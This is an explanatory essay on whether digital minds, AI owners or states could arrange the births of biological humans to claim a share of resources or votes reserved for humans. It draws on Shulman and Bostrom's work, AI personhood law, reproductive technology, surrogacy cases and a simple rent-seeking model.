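# Could AI systems or their owners produce biological humans to claim resources reserved for humans?

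## What is a reserved human share, and what loophole does it leave?

A reserved human share is a portion of wealth, income, natural resources or votes that only biological humans may hold. The idea comes up in discussions of a future in which people live alongside digital minds, which are designed AIs or emulations of human brains that run on computers and may have interests of their own. Anyone with enough hardware could make many copies of such a mind. If every copy counted as a citizen with a vote and a stipend, humans could end up with a very small share of the votes and stipends. Reserving a share for biological humans is one possible protection against this.

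The protection has a gap because a digital mind or its owner could arrange the birth of new biological humans and then try to profit from their shares. Here, a *producer* is whoever arranges a person's creation to gain from that person's share, and a *produced person* is the resulting biological human. "Produced" describes the producer's motive and implies nothing about the person's worth.

Almost nobody has written about this scheme directly. Philosophers have studied what would happen if minds could be copied, and lawyers have studied whether an AI may own anything, but no published analysis seems to connect those questions to human reproduction. Most claims about the scheme are therefore inferences from related subjects.

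### Why reserve anything for humans?

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) gives the fullest account of the underlying problem. Software can be copied exactly, quickly and cheaply once the hardware exists. As long as a copy earns enough to pay for the machine it runs on, somebody has a reason to build another machine, so the digital population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as the human population would in several centuries. Wages may fall as the copies multiply, perhaps to the cost of running a digital mind, which could be too little to keep a human alive. Humans would then need a basic income (a regular, unconditional payment to everyone) just when the number of claimants had no obvious limit.

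For example, if a state spends $200 billion a year on equal stipends for 10 million people, each person gets $20,000. If 990 million digital minds also become eligible and the budget stays the same, each recipient gets $200, which might be enough for a digital mind but not for a human. Shulman and Bostrom think humans would do no better if the money were divided by how much each recipient benefits, because the amount that buys a human one day of life might buy a digital mind a year.

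A critique written for Arb Research, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, replies that fairness need not mean equal stipends. Many states pay disabled people more because they need more, and few people call that discrimination against everyone else. Humans could claim a higher rate for the same reason, since they would cost more to support. The critique also notes that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence that digital minds will be cheaper to keep alive. The point about need seems right and makes a human supplement easier to defend, but it doesn't limit the number of claimants. A state that pays humans fifty times the digital rate still runs out of money if the digital population keeps growing.

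Votes raise the same difficulty. Under one person, one vote, a large enough population of copies controls the legislature, and through it taxes, transfer payments and property law. Brakel (2026), who opposes legal personhood for AI, observes in *Should AIs be people too?* that the principle rests on the assumption that nobody can mass-produce persons. Brakel has software in mind, but the assumption also covers biological persons, and the loophole depends on mass-producing them.

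Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding these outcomes requires some mix of favouring humans over digital minds of equal or greater moral status and restricting how fast digital minds reproduce. They worry that the favouritism might resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. In its defence, they point out that societies already protect minorities that are expensive to support, including the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

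All of this assumes that digital minds have interests that count. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that current artificial neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious one would lack the unified, lasting self that personhood requires. If that is also true of future systems, a human-only share would not be unfair to AI systems. The loophole would remain, however, because a company that owned unconscious machines could still pay for human births and hope to claim part of the share.

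### How large a share?

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing all resources between humans and "super-beneficiaries", their name for beings that turn resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency:

- 100% to humans
- 100% to super-beneficiaries
- 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans

A total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being they contain, would prefer to give the super-beneficiaries everything but should find giving them 99.99% about 99.99% as good. The authors suggest that humans would also give up little, because digital minds could make the economy so many orders of magnitude richer that 0.01% of it might be at least 90% as desirable as the whole from an ordinary human standpoint. So before anyone knows which side will prevail, both have reason to prefer this split to a gamble in which one side gets everything.

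The 90% figure is uncertain. Arb Research criticizes the paper for never explaining the reasoning behind it, and guesses that it rests on diminishing returns, since more wealth does a person little good past some high standard of living. Even if that is right, the figure depends on how many humans share the 0.01%, because an amount that makes eight billion people rich may do much less for eight trillion.

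In a later paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest three minimum levels for humanity, and they consider the case for each weaker than the case for the one before. First, everybody should have access to at least a fantastically good life. Second, everybody should have at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, assuming no extraterrestrials have a claim to it. Third, "incumbent humanity" should control a significant fraction of accessible natural resources and wealth, for example 10%, broadly distributed.

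One quadrillionth of the total for each of eight billion people adds up to only 0.0008%. Divided equally among today's population, the 0.01% reservation would give each person 12.5 quadrillionths, and the 10% reservation would give each person 12,500. The 0.01% reservation can cover a quadrillionth each for up to 100 billion humans, and the 10% reservation for up to 100 trillion. Nobody expects ordinary births to exceed those limits soon, but a very rich party could, in principle, exceed them by deliberately producing humans.

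### Fixed pools and per-head guarantees

A society could write its promise to humans in two ways. A *fixed pool* is a reserved total that all eligible people divide equally, so each new claimant shrinks every other share. With a pool of $1 trillion:

- 10 million people receive $100,000 each.
- 11 million people receive about $90,900 each.

A *per-head guarantee* is a set amount owed to each eligible person, so each new claimant adds to the total owed. With a guarantee of $100,000:

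- 10 million people are owed $1 trillion.
- 11 million people are owed $1.1 trillion.

The extra million people collect a similar sum either way, about $91 billion from the fixed pool and $100 billion under the guarantee, but different people pay for it. Under the fixed pool, the original 10 million lose roughly $9,100 each. Under the guarantee they lose nothing directly, and whoever funds the scheme pays instead, which in a mostly digital economy would largely mean digital minds and their owners. Who pays should affect who notices the problem and who has a reason to stop it.

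Votes always behave like a fixed pool, because there is only one government to control. If a million new voters bring an electorate to 11 million, they hold one-eleventh of the power, and everyone else holds less. Bostrom and Shulman use neither term, but their quadrillionth is a per-head guarantee. Their 10% would become a fixed pool if a society chose to divide it equally, though they ask only that it be distributed broadly.

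### The loophole

Both forms exclude software. A digital mind could copy itself a billion times without affecting the reserved share, because none of the copies would be a biological human. But neither form limits the number of biological humans. A child whose birth a company arranged and paid for is as human as any other, so if being a biological human is the only requirement, that child is entitled to a full share.

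Restricting digital reproduction, the other half of Shulman and Bostrom's remedy, does not help, because the scheme involves no digital reproduction. The restriction may even make matters worse. If making more copies brings no more income or votes, a digital mind that wants either has to get them another way, and producing humans is one of the few ways a human-only rule leaves open. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a birth and a childhood cost, and on how much of the child's share the producer ends up receiving.

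The phrase "incumbent humanity" suggests a different kind of rule, but Bostrom and Shulman do not say whether it means the people alive when the reservation begins, those people and their descendants, or the human species at any given time. Only the last reading would automatically include every produced person.

### The garden-debris reactor

Shulman and Bostrom describe something close to this scheme in a thought experiment. Suppose people could pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and have a baby every few minutes. At one baby every five minutes, a single reactor would produce about 105,000 children a year. They think societies would probably restrict the practice, because some people would create enormous numbers of children they couldn't support, which would soon bankrupt any welfare system. They mention bonds and birth permits as possible restrictions.

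As in the loophole, the new claimants are biological humans, somebody is making them on an industrial scale, and a fund that promises something to each person cannot cover all their claims. If the prediction about how societies would react is right, the public accepts unlimited human reproduction partly because humans reproduce slowly.

The thought experiment differs from the reserved-share scheme in who produces the humans. Its producers are human parents, who already belong to the group with a claim on the welfare system. They may not be seeking money, and the trouble is only that they leave others to support their children. In the reserved-share scheme, the producer may be an outsider who is barred from holding a share and creates people who are not barred. Shulman and Bostrom also use the reactor for a different purpose. They argue that if limits on reproduction would be acceptable for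 humans who could multiply like this, similar limits may be acceptable for digital minds, which really can. They are not forecasting mass human births, but the reserved-share loophole raises the question of what happens if somebody does find a reason to produce humans in bulk.

A companion example in the same passage is closer to the producer's motive, because the maker creates people for the sake of their entitlements. If people could make exact duplicates of themselves, the authors expect constitutional changes to stop elections from being decided by who could afford the most "voting-clones". One option would make the creator share a single vote with the copies. A producer of ordinary children could count on their votes far less, because children, unlike duplicates, don't begin with their maker's opinions.

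### Who could the producers be?

One candidate is a digital mind that owns property, though none exists today. Ownership depends on legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties. A 2025 discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, lists the ability to own property among the things legal personality usually includes, as quoted in Artificial Lawyer's *Should AI Be Granted ‘Legal Personality’?* (2025). AI systems currently have no separate legal personality, according to the same paper, as quoted in Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025). *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* counts twelve US states with bills since 2022 that deny AI systems personhood, consciousness or both, and four where such bills have passed: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee.

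Delaware may go in the other direction. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, describe an "artificial intelligence company" whose daily affairs an AI agent would manage. At the agent's direction, the company could hold and sell property, take on debts and go to court. John Nay runs the firm leading the project and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, so they write as advocates. The company, not the agent, would own the property, and each company would have a single member, a person or another entity, responsible for keeping it funded. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, therefore overstates the plan a little by saying it offers an AI agent its own legal identity for the first time.

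The companies would operate only inside a supervised trial that lapses after 30 months. As of 19 November 2026, the bill was still a draft that no legislator had introduced (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). If it passes, an AI company could do anything a company can do, its principal drafter told Spotlight Delaware (2026). On that reading, it could sign a contract with a fertility clinic unless the officials running the trial objected. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has also floated "non-human corporations", according to Brakel, but an outline in a newspaper does not give an AI legal title to anything. As of late 2026, no jurisdiction appears to let an AI own property in its own right.

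Humans and companies that already own AI systems could carry out the scheme. A human owner would hold one reserved share and might want the benefit of a thousand. A company would hold none, because a human-only rule would exclude it just as it would exclude a digital mind. Hoel and Aguirre call a company a juristic person, an entity with some of the rights of a natural person. An AI could also organise the scheme without owning anything. Quinn describes a San Francisco shop where an AI agent named Luna sets prices, manages stock and hires the staff. Laws against AI personhood do not affect producers of this sort.

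States could also have a motive to produce humans, and it would be strongest if the reserved share were global. If governments divided humanity's 10% by population, a country with a small part of the world's population would nearly double its allotment by doubling its numbers. Bostrom and Shulman worry that profit-seeking firms and states may create digital minds without having the instincts and sympathies that usually lead parents to protect their children. The same worry applies to produced children. A state would also have an advantage in carrying out the scheme, because it writes the law on parentage and decides whom to register as a citizen.

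## How many people could one producer bring into being?

With paid surrogates, one producer can already have dozens of children, and at least one man reportedly has more than 100. A billionaire could afford thousands but would struggle to find enough women willing to carry them. Anything close to the output of Shulman and Bostrom's imagined reactor would require an artificial womb that can support an embryo from conception to birth. No mammal is known to have been born that way.

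### Eggs and sperm

The supply of sperm hardly limits how many children one producer could bring into being. According to Burleigh (2026), in *Chinese billionaire who has fathered more than 100 children*, Pavel Durov, founder of the messaging app Telegram, has helped conceive at least 100 babies in 12 countries, mostly by donating to a sperm clinic.

Eggs are much scarcer. A donor takes hormones for about two weeks, and a doctor then collects perhaps ten or fifteen eggs with a needle. Many of those eggs never become embryos fit to transfer, so a producer who wants a thousand children needs hundreds of donors. *In vitro gametogenesis*, making eggs or sperm from other body cells in a laboratory, might remove that limit. Two American groups have made partial progress, but only one of their methods would increase the number of eggs.

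Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team at Oregon Health & Science University published the first method in September 2025. The researchers replaced the nucleus of a donated egg with the nucleus of a skin cell. A skin cell has 46 chromosomes and an egg should have 23, so they induced a kind of cell division they call "mitomeiosis", which discards half the chromosomes. Adding sperm was not enough to start this division, so they had to trigger it with a chemical. They made 82 eggs this way. According to Scimex's *Human eggs made from skin cells can be fertilised*, about 9% of the fertilised eggs, or roughly seven, reached the blastocyst stage, around day six, when a clinic would normally transfer an embryo to a uterus. The team grew none of them any further. The chromosomes had sorted at random, without exchanging segments as they do in a natural egg, and many of the embryos had defects that ruled out a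 healthy baby.

Even if the defects disappeared, the Oregon method would do little to increase the number of people a producer could create. It changes whose genes a donated egg carries, and every attempt still uses up one egg.

The other method, from a company called Conception, begins with a blood sample. *Conception Grows First Early Human Eggs From Stem Cells* (Langtree, 2026) reprints the company's July 2026 announcement. Conception turned blood cells into stem cells, then into the precursors of eggs and the helper cells that surround them in an ovary. These formed "mini-ovaries", in which some of the precursors became primary oocytes, the earliest form of a human egg. The company reports making thousands of mini-ovaries containing millions of future egg cells.

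None of these eggs is mature, and nobody has fertilised one. Conception still has to grow them to the size at which a doctor would collect them. It expects to succeed because it has done this with donated human tissue. All of this is the company's account. Research in mice gives some reason to take the approach seriously. Katsuhiko Hayashi, who now collaborates with Conception, made usable eggs from mouse skin cells in 2016, and the resulting pups lived normal lifespans and had pups of their own. If the human version works as well, a few blood samples could replace hundreds of egg donors.

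### Fertilisation and embryo editing

Machines can already do a good part of the laboratory work in IVF. In 2023 *MIT Technology Review* reported the birth of two girls after a robot built by the start-up Overture Life injected sperm into eggs at a New York clinic. In a 2025 paper in *Reproductive BioMedicine Online*, a team from another company, Conceivable Life Sciences, described a birth in Mexico. Its system performed all 23 steps of the injection, some on its own and others at the command of an operator who could be in another country. Each egg took about ten minutes, longer than a skilled person takes.

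A doctor still collects the eggs and places the embryo in the uterus. Automation may make IVF cheaper, but the main obstacle to producing people in bulk is finding women to carry the embryos, not staffing the laboratory. An owner whose robot fertilises a thousand eggs in a week still has to find those women.

Editing an embryo's genes wouldn't add to the number of children either, though it could interest a producer who wanted to choose their traits. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos, twin girls, in 2018. A third child was born later, and a Chinese court sent He to prison for three years. The edits did not match the natural variant He was trying to copy, and they may not have reached every cell. Later laboratory work found that cutting a human embryo's DNA can make it lose large pieces of a chromosome, or the whole chromosome. Even so, at least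 two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced in 2025 that they would work on editing embryos.

Animal breeders can get around unreliable edits by editing cells in a dish first, then checking them and discarding the failures before making any embryo. In 2025 Colossal Biosciences, a Texas company that wants to recreate extinct species, announced that it had made wolf pups resembling the extinct dire wolf. *The Woolly Mammoth's Comeback Is Taking Longer Than Expected* (Kluger, 2026) reports that Colossal's scientists made 20 edits to grey wolf cells, moved the nucleus of an edited cell into an emptied dog egg and implanted the embryo in a dog. In humans the same procedure would be reproductive cloning, which many countries ban. Eggs grown from edited stem cells might give the same control without cloning, so progress on laboratory-made eggs would probably make editing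 easier too.

### The first weeks

IVF clinics grow embryos for five or six days. In 2016 two research groups grew human embryos for 12 or 13 days after fertilisation and then stopped, because many countries' laws or guidelines set a limit of 14 days. So nobody knows how much longer a human embryo could survive in a dish.

Experiments with mice have gone further. Jacob Hanna's laboratory at the Weizmann Institute in Israel reported in *Nature* in 2021 that it had removed mouse embryos from the uterus on about day five and kept them growing until day 11, in rotating bottles of nutrient fluid with controlled gases. A mouse pregnancy lasts about 20 days, so the experiment covered nearly a third of it, including the period when the main organs form. The embryos then died. By that age an embryo is too big for oxygen to soak in from outside, and it needs a placenta connected to a blood supply.

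A Chinese team has also removed the egg and sperm, in work on mice. *中国团队Nature发文* (吴, 2026), an article in the business outlet Yicai, describes a paper that Ding Sheng's group at Tsinghua University published in *Nature* in October 2026. The group used chemicals to return mouse cells to a totipotent state, in which a single cell can form every part of an embryo and its placenta. They grew these cells into embryo models that developed past the blastocyst stage and began to form organs, with blood vessels, beating heart tissue and precursors of eggs and sperm. Ding once described the aim, figuratively, as a mouse jumping out of the incubator.

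The method has not yet produced a complete mouse. Fewer of the models survive at each stage, some of their structures differ from those of a natural embryo, and Ding can't yet tell whether the culture conditions or the models themselves cause these problems. Ding expects work with human cells to face technical obstacles and much stricter ethical review. If the method did transfer to humans, a producer would need no egg donors. But the producer would still need surrogates even if the method fully succeeded, because Ding's stated ultimate goal is to put a model into a uterus and get a healthy mouse.

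### The last weeks

At the other end of pregnancy, several teams are building partial artificial wombs for dangerously premature babies. The fetus lies in fluid, and tubes in the umbilical cord carry its blood to a device that adds oxygen and removes carbon dioxide, as a placenta would. Researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia kept fetal lambs growing in such a system for up to four weeks, according to Asimov Press' *To Be Born in a Bag*, and the US Food and Drug Administration has since begun to consider human trials.

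In July 2026 a Barcelona team presented its own results with sheep at a press conference. Fetuses regularly survived for 14 days in its artificial placenta, and for 21 days at most, according to Europa Press' *Desarrollan una placenta artificial donde los fetos prematuros pueden sobrevivir 21 días* (2026). One sheep, Gaia, was alive more than a year later, and the team rated her neurological development as normal. A sheep's pregnancy lasts about 21 weeks, so the longest run replaced about a seventh of it. The project had cost €7.65 million over five years. Its leader, Eduard Gratacós, thinks 10 to 14 days of reliable survival is enough for regulators to authorise a human study. In September he and his colleague Elisenda Eixarch told the Spanish radio station Onda Cero (2026) that they hoped for a first human test in two or three years.

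A team in Perth, Australia, is less optimistic. Its leader, Matt Kemp, estimates that clinical use is at least 10 to 15 years away because each refinement reveals new technical problems (Xinhua, *Researchers working on artificial placentas for premature babies*, 2026). The two forecasts are compatible, since a first human test can come many years before routine treatment. But the Barcelona team is about to raise €7 million or €8 million for its next phase, which may influence its timetable.

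These devices need little human effort from minute to minute. Barcelona's has constant remote monitoring, and Perth's has no external pump because the fetal heart does the pumping. But none of the teams is trying to replace pregnancy. Kemp wants to give premature babies another three or four weeks. A human fetus moved to a device at 24 weeks would need about 16 weeks there to reach full term, four times as long as the best result in lambs. A woman would still have carried it for more than half of the pregnancy, and a surgeon would have had to transfer it.

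A developing human still depends on a woman's body for about four months in the middle of pregnancy. Human embryos have lived in a dish until about day 13, and the artificial placentas are meant for fetuses of roughly five months or more. There is no obvious way to extend either method to cover the months in between. The embryo has to build a placenta during that time, and its blood vessels are too small for surgeons to connect to a machine.

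### A complete pregnancy outside the body

Colossal Biosciences is the best-known company trying to cover the whole of a pregnancy. It has a strong commercial reason, since an artificial womb would let it produce mammoths without elephant surrogates. Its Australian laboratory works with the fat-tailed dunnart, a mouse-sized marsupial whose pregnancy lasts 13 days. The company divides that pregnancy into three stages and reports that dunnart embryos have developed in its artificial womb during each of them. Software measures chemical signals and calculates which gases and nutrients the animal needs, and a robotic system delivers them in real time. If the description is accurate, this is the most automated part of the process from cell to birth.

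The company has managed the transition from the second stage to the third but not from the first to the second, so no embryo has gone all the way through. It aims to bring a mammal to birth entirely outside a surrogate's body "within the year". As of early December 2026 no such birth had been reported, and Colossal's other projects still relied on living mothers. Two more of its engineered wolf pups, announced on 1 December, had developed inside a grey wolf (Takahashi, 2026, *Colossal Biosciences announces birth of two more dire wolves*). Andrew Pask, the biologist in charge of the dunnart work, also hopes to recreate the thylacine, or Tasmanian tiger, by 2036. In September he was still planning for a dunnart to give birth to it and keep it in her pouch for about two weeks (The New Daily, 2026, *Science on verge of catching a Tasmanian tiger by the gene trail*).

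A dunnart birth would be a real achievement, but weak evidence about what is possible in humans. IFLScience explains that marsupials are a convenient place to start because their pregnancies are short and their placentas superficial. A human pregnancy lasts about 266 days from fertilisation, 20 times as long as a dunnart's, and the human placenta grows deep into the wall of the uterus. Marsupials are also born at a very early stage and do most of their growing in the pouch; Pask expects a newborn thylacine to be the size of a grain of rice.

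Colossal is also working on the harder problem. In a separate experiment, it implanted a mouse embryo's placenta in an artificial material, where the placenta has begun to merge with artificial blood vessels. If this worked, it would supply what Hanna's mouse embryos lacked at day 11. So far the only source is the company's brief description.

Colossal's announcements tend to go beyond the published evidence. National Geographic's *This chick hatched from an artificial egg* reports that in May 2026 the company announced 26 healthy chicks from an "artificial egg" without a peer-reviewed paper. A bird embryo feeds on yolk and needs no placenta, so the chicks don't bring an artificial womb for mammals much closer. Kluger reports that the company has moved the expected birth of its first mammoth from 2028 to the early 2030s. This record is a reason to treat its target for an artificial womb as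 an ambition rather than a forecast.

Fact-checkers found no evidence for a widely shared story about a robot that could carry a baby to term. In August 2025, news sites around the world reported that a Chinese company, Kaiwa Technology, would soon unveil a humanoid robot with an artificial womb in its abdomen, priced at under 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). The reports named its inventor as Zhang Qifeng, a scientist with a doctorate from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, but the university told *Live Science* that it had no record of such a graduate and that nobody there had done research of that kind.

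### What paid surrogacy already allows

A producer could already use gestational surrogacy. A clinic makes an embryo from the client's or a donor's egg and sperm and transfers it to a woman who has agreed, usually for a fee, to carry the child. She is not genetically related to the baby. Nothing in biology prevents a client from hiring twenty women at once, and several people have done something similar.

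Mitsutoki Shigeta, the son of a wealthy Japanese businessman, fathered 13 children by Thai surrogates. His case became public in August 2014, when police found nine babies and their nannies in a Bangkok apartment. Mariam Kukunashvili, who founded a surrogacy clinic he had used, told the Associated Press that he wanted 10 to 15 babies a year and planned to continue until he died. According to her, he also said he wanted to win elections and could use his big family for voting. In February 2018 a Bangkok court awarded him sole custody of all 13, after accepting that he had the money to look after them and finding no sign of trafficking.

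The remark about voting is the closest thing on record to the motive behind the reserved-share scheme, but it is second-hand, and his lawyer said he wanted a large family. Having children would have been a poor way to win elections, because thirteen children add at most thirteen votes, and none of them can vote until they grow up. Even 15 babies a year for 40 years would have given him 600 children, enough to decide an election only in a place as small as a village.

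*The Chinese Billionaires Having Dozens of U.S.-Born Babies Via Surrogate* (Long, Foldy and Wei, 2025) reports that clerks at a Los Angeles family court noticed repeated surrogacy petitions from Xu Bo, a Chinese video-game billionaire. He was seeking parental rights to at least four unborn children, and the court found at least eight more whom he had fathered or was in the process of fathering. At a confidential hearing in the summer of 2023, he appeared by video from China and, according to people who attended, said he hoped to have about 20 US-born children, all boys, to take over his business one day. Several of his children were living with nannies in nearby Irvine, and he had not yet met them. The judge, Amy Pellman, denied his request for parental rights, although courts usually grant such requests quickly.

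The total number of Xu's children is disputed, but the dispute is mostly about where they were born. When a former girlfriend claimed that he had 300 children, his company, Duoyi Network, put the number at "only a little over 100". It accuses the *Wall Street Journal*, which published the investigation, of fabricating information, and maintains that only 12 of the children were born in the United States, according to Burleigh. The Los Angeles court also counted at least 12. If both of the company's figures are right, most of the children were born outside the United States, and nobody seems to have established where.

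Pellman's decision left the children without a legal parent, at least temporarily. In April 2024, a social media account linked to Xu claimed that he had appealed, had won every case that went to trial and had just received one of the children. There is no public record of such an appeal, according to IBTimes UK's *Chinese Billionaire With 100+ US‑Born Surrogate Children Has Parental Petition Denied*. US surrogacy proceedings are usually private, as Long and colleagues point out, so the lack of a record does not settle what happened to the children.

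The third case involves Guojun Xuan and Silvia Zhang, a couple in Arcadia, near Los Angeles. In May 2025, after a baby in their care went to hospital with head injuries, the authorities removed 21 children from them, most under three years old. Police arrested the couple and released them four days later without charge. Zhang told one of the surrogates that they were not selling children and simply wanted a family. The United States has no federal rules on surrogacy and leaves the matter to the states (White and Riddle, 2025, *Bizarre discovery of 21 children in LA home raises questions*).

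The New Yorker's *A wealthy couple obtained dozens of children through surrogates* explains how the couple did this without anyone objecting. Zhang set up her own agency, Mark Surrogacy, which recruited women in several states, partly through Facebook, for a base fee of $45,000, about average for surrogacy. The agency told Kayla Elliott, a surrogate in Texas, that the couple had one daughter who wanted a sibling. Elliott was 17 weeks pregnant when another surrogate told her that the couple already had 13 children.

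Several surrogates were still pregnant when the police stepped in and the first 21 children were taken away. By May 2026 six more children had been born and had also gone into foster care, and the court case over the parents' alleged cruelty was continuing, according to a summary of The New Yorker's *The Fate of Twenty-One Los Angeles Siblings* (2026). A regulator who discovers a producer late may also have to find homes for babies born over the following nine months.

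As far as anyone knows, none of these people was trying to claim a reserved share, but their cases show what one client with money can arrange, often from a distance. Long and colleagues report that some Chinese parents have had American children without visiting the United States, by shipping their genetic material to a clinic and hiring agencies, lawyers and nannies to do the rest. Elliott dealt with Mark Surrogacy mostly by texting a coordinator. An AI agent with access to a bank account could probably handle most of that correspondence today, although the contracts and court petitions would still need a human or a company as a party.

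### What limits the numbers

**Money** is a weak limit for the very rich. Long and colleagues put the cost at up to $200,000 per child, so $1 billion would pay for at least 5,000 births, not counting the cost of raising the children. Some clients have already tried to place larger orders than Xu's. One Californian agency owner told Long and colleagues about a client who wanted 100 children and had spread the request over several agencies. Nathan Zhang, who runs a chain of fertility clinics, described a businessman who wanted more than 200 at once. Zhang asked how he planned to raise them, got no answer and turned him away.

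The number of **surrogates** is a much stronger limit. If a surrogate can give birth once every 18 months, a million births a year would take 1.5 million healthy, screened and willing women. Producers would have to add about 80 million people to reduce each person's share of a fixed global pool by just 1%. In a country of 100,000 people, though, roughly a thousand births would have the same effect on a national pool, and an unusually rich producer might manage that many with surrogates alone.

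Surrogates can also find out that others are carrying children for the same people. The women who carried children for the Arcadia couple found one another on Facebook, compared the identical jade bracelets they had received and began to investigate. Elliott posted what she had learned on TikTok. Another surrogate, Hallie Weaver in Georgia, told Zhang she was in labour, as her contract required, but had the hospital admit only visitors who knew a password. She took the baby home herself. Before the birth, the couple had no court order naming them as parents, and Weaver had learned that without one the law might treat her as the child's mother.

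**Eggs** matter less at present, because a producer who can find a thousand surrogates can presumably find a few hundred donors.

Courts are unpredictable. A judge in Bangkok gave Shigeta his children, while a judge in Los Angeles refused a similar request from Xu. The Los Angeles judge refused only because Xu's petitions had reached the same court under the same name. A producer who filed in several states, or used several nominal parents, might have escaped attention. Changes in the law are more dependable but tend to come after the fact. Thailand barred foreigners from commercial surrogacy in 2015, after Shigeta's children were born.

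A full artificial womb would remove the need for surrogates, who could act as witnesses or claim to be the child's parents. Births might still be expensive. If Elliott's $45,000 is typical of what surrogates of Chinese clients receive, the base fee is less than a quarter of the $200,000 top price, and the machine would also cost money to build and run. Courts would still decide who the parents were, unless the producer was a state that controlled its courts. The number of egg donors would become the tightest biological limit until eggs could be made in a laboratory.

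With both technologies, output would depend mainly on how many machines a producer could afford, a limit that a wealthy AI owner is well placed to overcome. Producing humans would still be far slower than copying software. At 266 days per pregnancy, one artificial womb could deliver at most 1.4 babies a year, so a producer would need about 77,000 of them to match the 105,000 children from a single garden-debris reactor. A person, or conceivably a machine, would also have to raise each child.

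## When would producing people for their shares pay?

Producing a person pays if the producer's part of that person's share is worth more than the cost of creating and raising them. A surrogate birth in the United States and an ordinary American childhood together cost about $450,000 today. In a much richer economy, even a very small reservation could be worth several times that per human. The number of people created would then depend on how many producers compete and on whether the reservation is a fixed pool or a per-head guarantee.

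Nobody seems to have published a model of this decision. The model below is new and leaves a lot out, but it shows which numbers matter.

### A lone producer and a fixed pool

Suppose P existing people divide a fixed pool worth R equally. A producer adds N people, so everyone's share falls from R/P to R/(P + N). Each produced person costs c to create and raise. The *captured fraction*, k, is the part of a produced person's share that ends up benefiting the producer. It depends largely on the law, and the model takes it as given. The producer's profit is then:

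profit = kRN/(P + N) − cN

When the producer creates the first person, a share is still worth almost exactly R/P. So the scheme is worth starting only if:

kR/P > c

For example, suppose 8 billion people have shares worth $1 million each, so R is $8 quadrillion. The producer captures half of each share (k = 0.5) and pays $125,000 to produce each person. The first produced person brings in $500,000, for a profit of $375,000. The existing people together lose about $1 million, or roughly a hundredth of a cent each, which nobody would notice.

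Later people bring in less. Each one dilutes the pool, which also reduces what the producer gets from everyone already produced. A lone producer stops when one more person would add as much to costs as to income. Setting the derivative of profit to zero gives:

P + N = √(kRP/c)

In the example, that is 16 billion people. The producer creates 8 billion of them, and every share halves to $500,000. The existing people lose $4 quadrillion in total. Half of that goes to the produced people, who keep $250,000 each. A quarter covers the costs of production, and the producer keeps the last quarter, $1 quadrillion, as profit.

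These numbers show the direction of the incentive and are not a forecast. Creating 8 billion people over 20 years would take 400 million births a year, or about 290 million artificial wombs in continuous use. The formulas also assume that c is constant however many people the producer orders, which would not be true of surrogacy.

### Competing producers

A producer with rivals has less reason to hold back, since the rivals will take whatever gain is left. Each still cares about diluting the shares of its own produced people but not about diluting anyone else's. With enough producers, production continues until the captured part of a share only just covers the cost:

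P + N = kR/c

In the example, the total population is 32 billion, including 24 billion produced people. The results for intermediate numbers of producers assume that all producers are the same size and that each produces the number of people that is best for it, given what the others do.

| Number of producers | People produced | Value of each share | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 billion | $500,000 | $1,000 trillion |
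| 2 | 13.9 billion | $366,000 | $804 trillion |
| 10 | 21.7 billion | $270,000 | $213 trillion |
| Unlimited | 24 billion | $250,000 | None |

With unlimited competition, each share ends up worth c/k, whatever the size of the pool. If society doubled the pool to $16 quadrillion, producers would raise the total population to 64 billion and everyone would still have $250,000. Cheaper production would make people poorer, with each share falling to $25,000 if c fell to $12,500. Shulman and Bostrom describe a similar process in the labour market, where copying could push a digital mind's wages down to the cost of running it.

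Economists call this spending rent-seeking because it goes towards capturing existing wealth rather than creating more. In a common model of rent-seeking, contestants in effect buy lottery tickets, and each one's chance of winning equals its fraction of all the tickets. The reserved-share scheme has the same mathematics. The prize is kR, each produced person is a ticket that costs c, and the existing population already holds P tickets.

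Early estimates of the cost of rent-seeking assumed that rivals would together spend as much as the prize was worth. Later models with a fixed number of contestants sometimes gave lower totals and sometimes higher ones. Higgins, Shughart and Tollison (1985), in *Efficient rents 2 free entry and efficient rent seeking*, object that such models don't explain how many contestants there will be. That gap matters here because the number of producers makes the difference between 8 billion produced people and 24 billion. The number of producers would probably depend on who could afford the equipment and the lawyers.

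Spending in real contests often stops well short of the theoretical limit. Companies, for example, tend to spend far less on lobbying than the favours they seek are worth, and one of several explanations economists have proposed is that they dislike risk. Producers might be cautious too, but they can start with one person and see whether the money arrives, whereas a lobbyist may spend a lot and get nothing.

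Producing people for their shares also differs morally from other rent-seeking. Economists usually treat money spent on rent-seeking as wasted, but this spending creates people, who may be glad to be alive. The model counts what existing people lose and gives no value to a produced person's life.

### No natural limit under a per-head guarantee

If society instead guarantees $1 million to each human, the producer makes the same $375,000 profit on the ten-billionth person as on the first, so even a lone producer has no reason to stop. Producing 24 billion people would raise the payer's bill from $8 quadrillion to $32 quadrillion.

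Production stops only when the payer can't or won't pay. Suppose the payer can afford $80 quadrillion, enough to give 80 billion people $1 million each. If it divides that sum equally among everyone once the population exceeds 80 billion, the guarantee becomes a fixed pool, and competing producers would continue until there were 320 billion people with $250,000 each. A real payer would probably change the rules long before that, and producers who expected the change would have a reason to produce people sooner.

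### How large could a share be?

In today's economy, the 0.01% reservation in Shulman and Bostrom's example would provide far less than a million dollars per person. The world produces roughly $110 trillion a year, and 0.01% of that is $11 billion, or about $1.40 for each human. That is too little to give anyone a reason to produce a child for the share.

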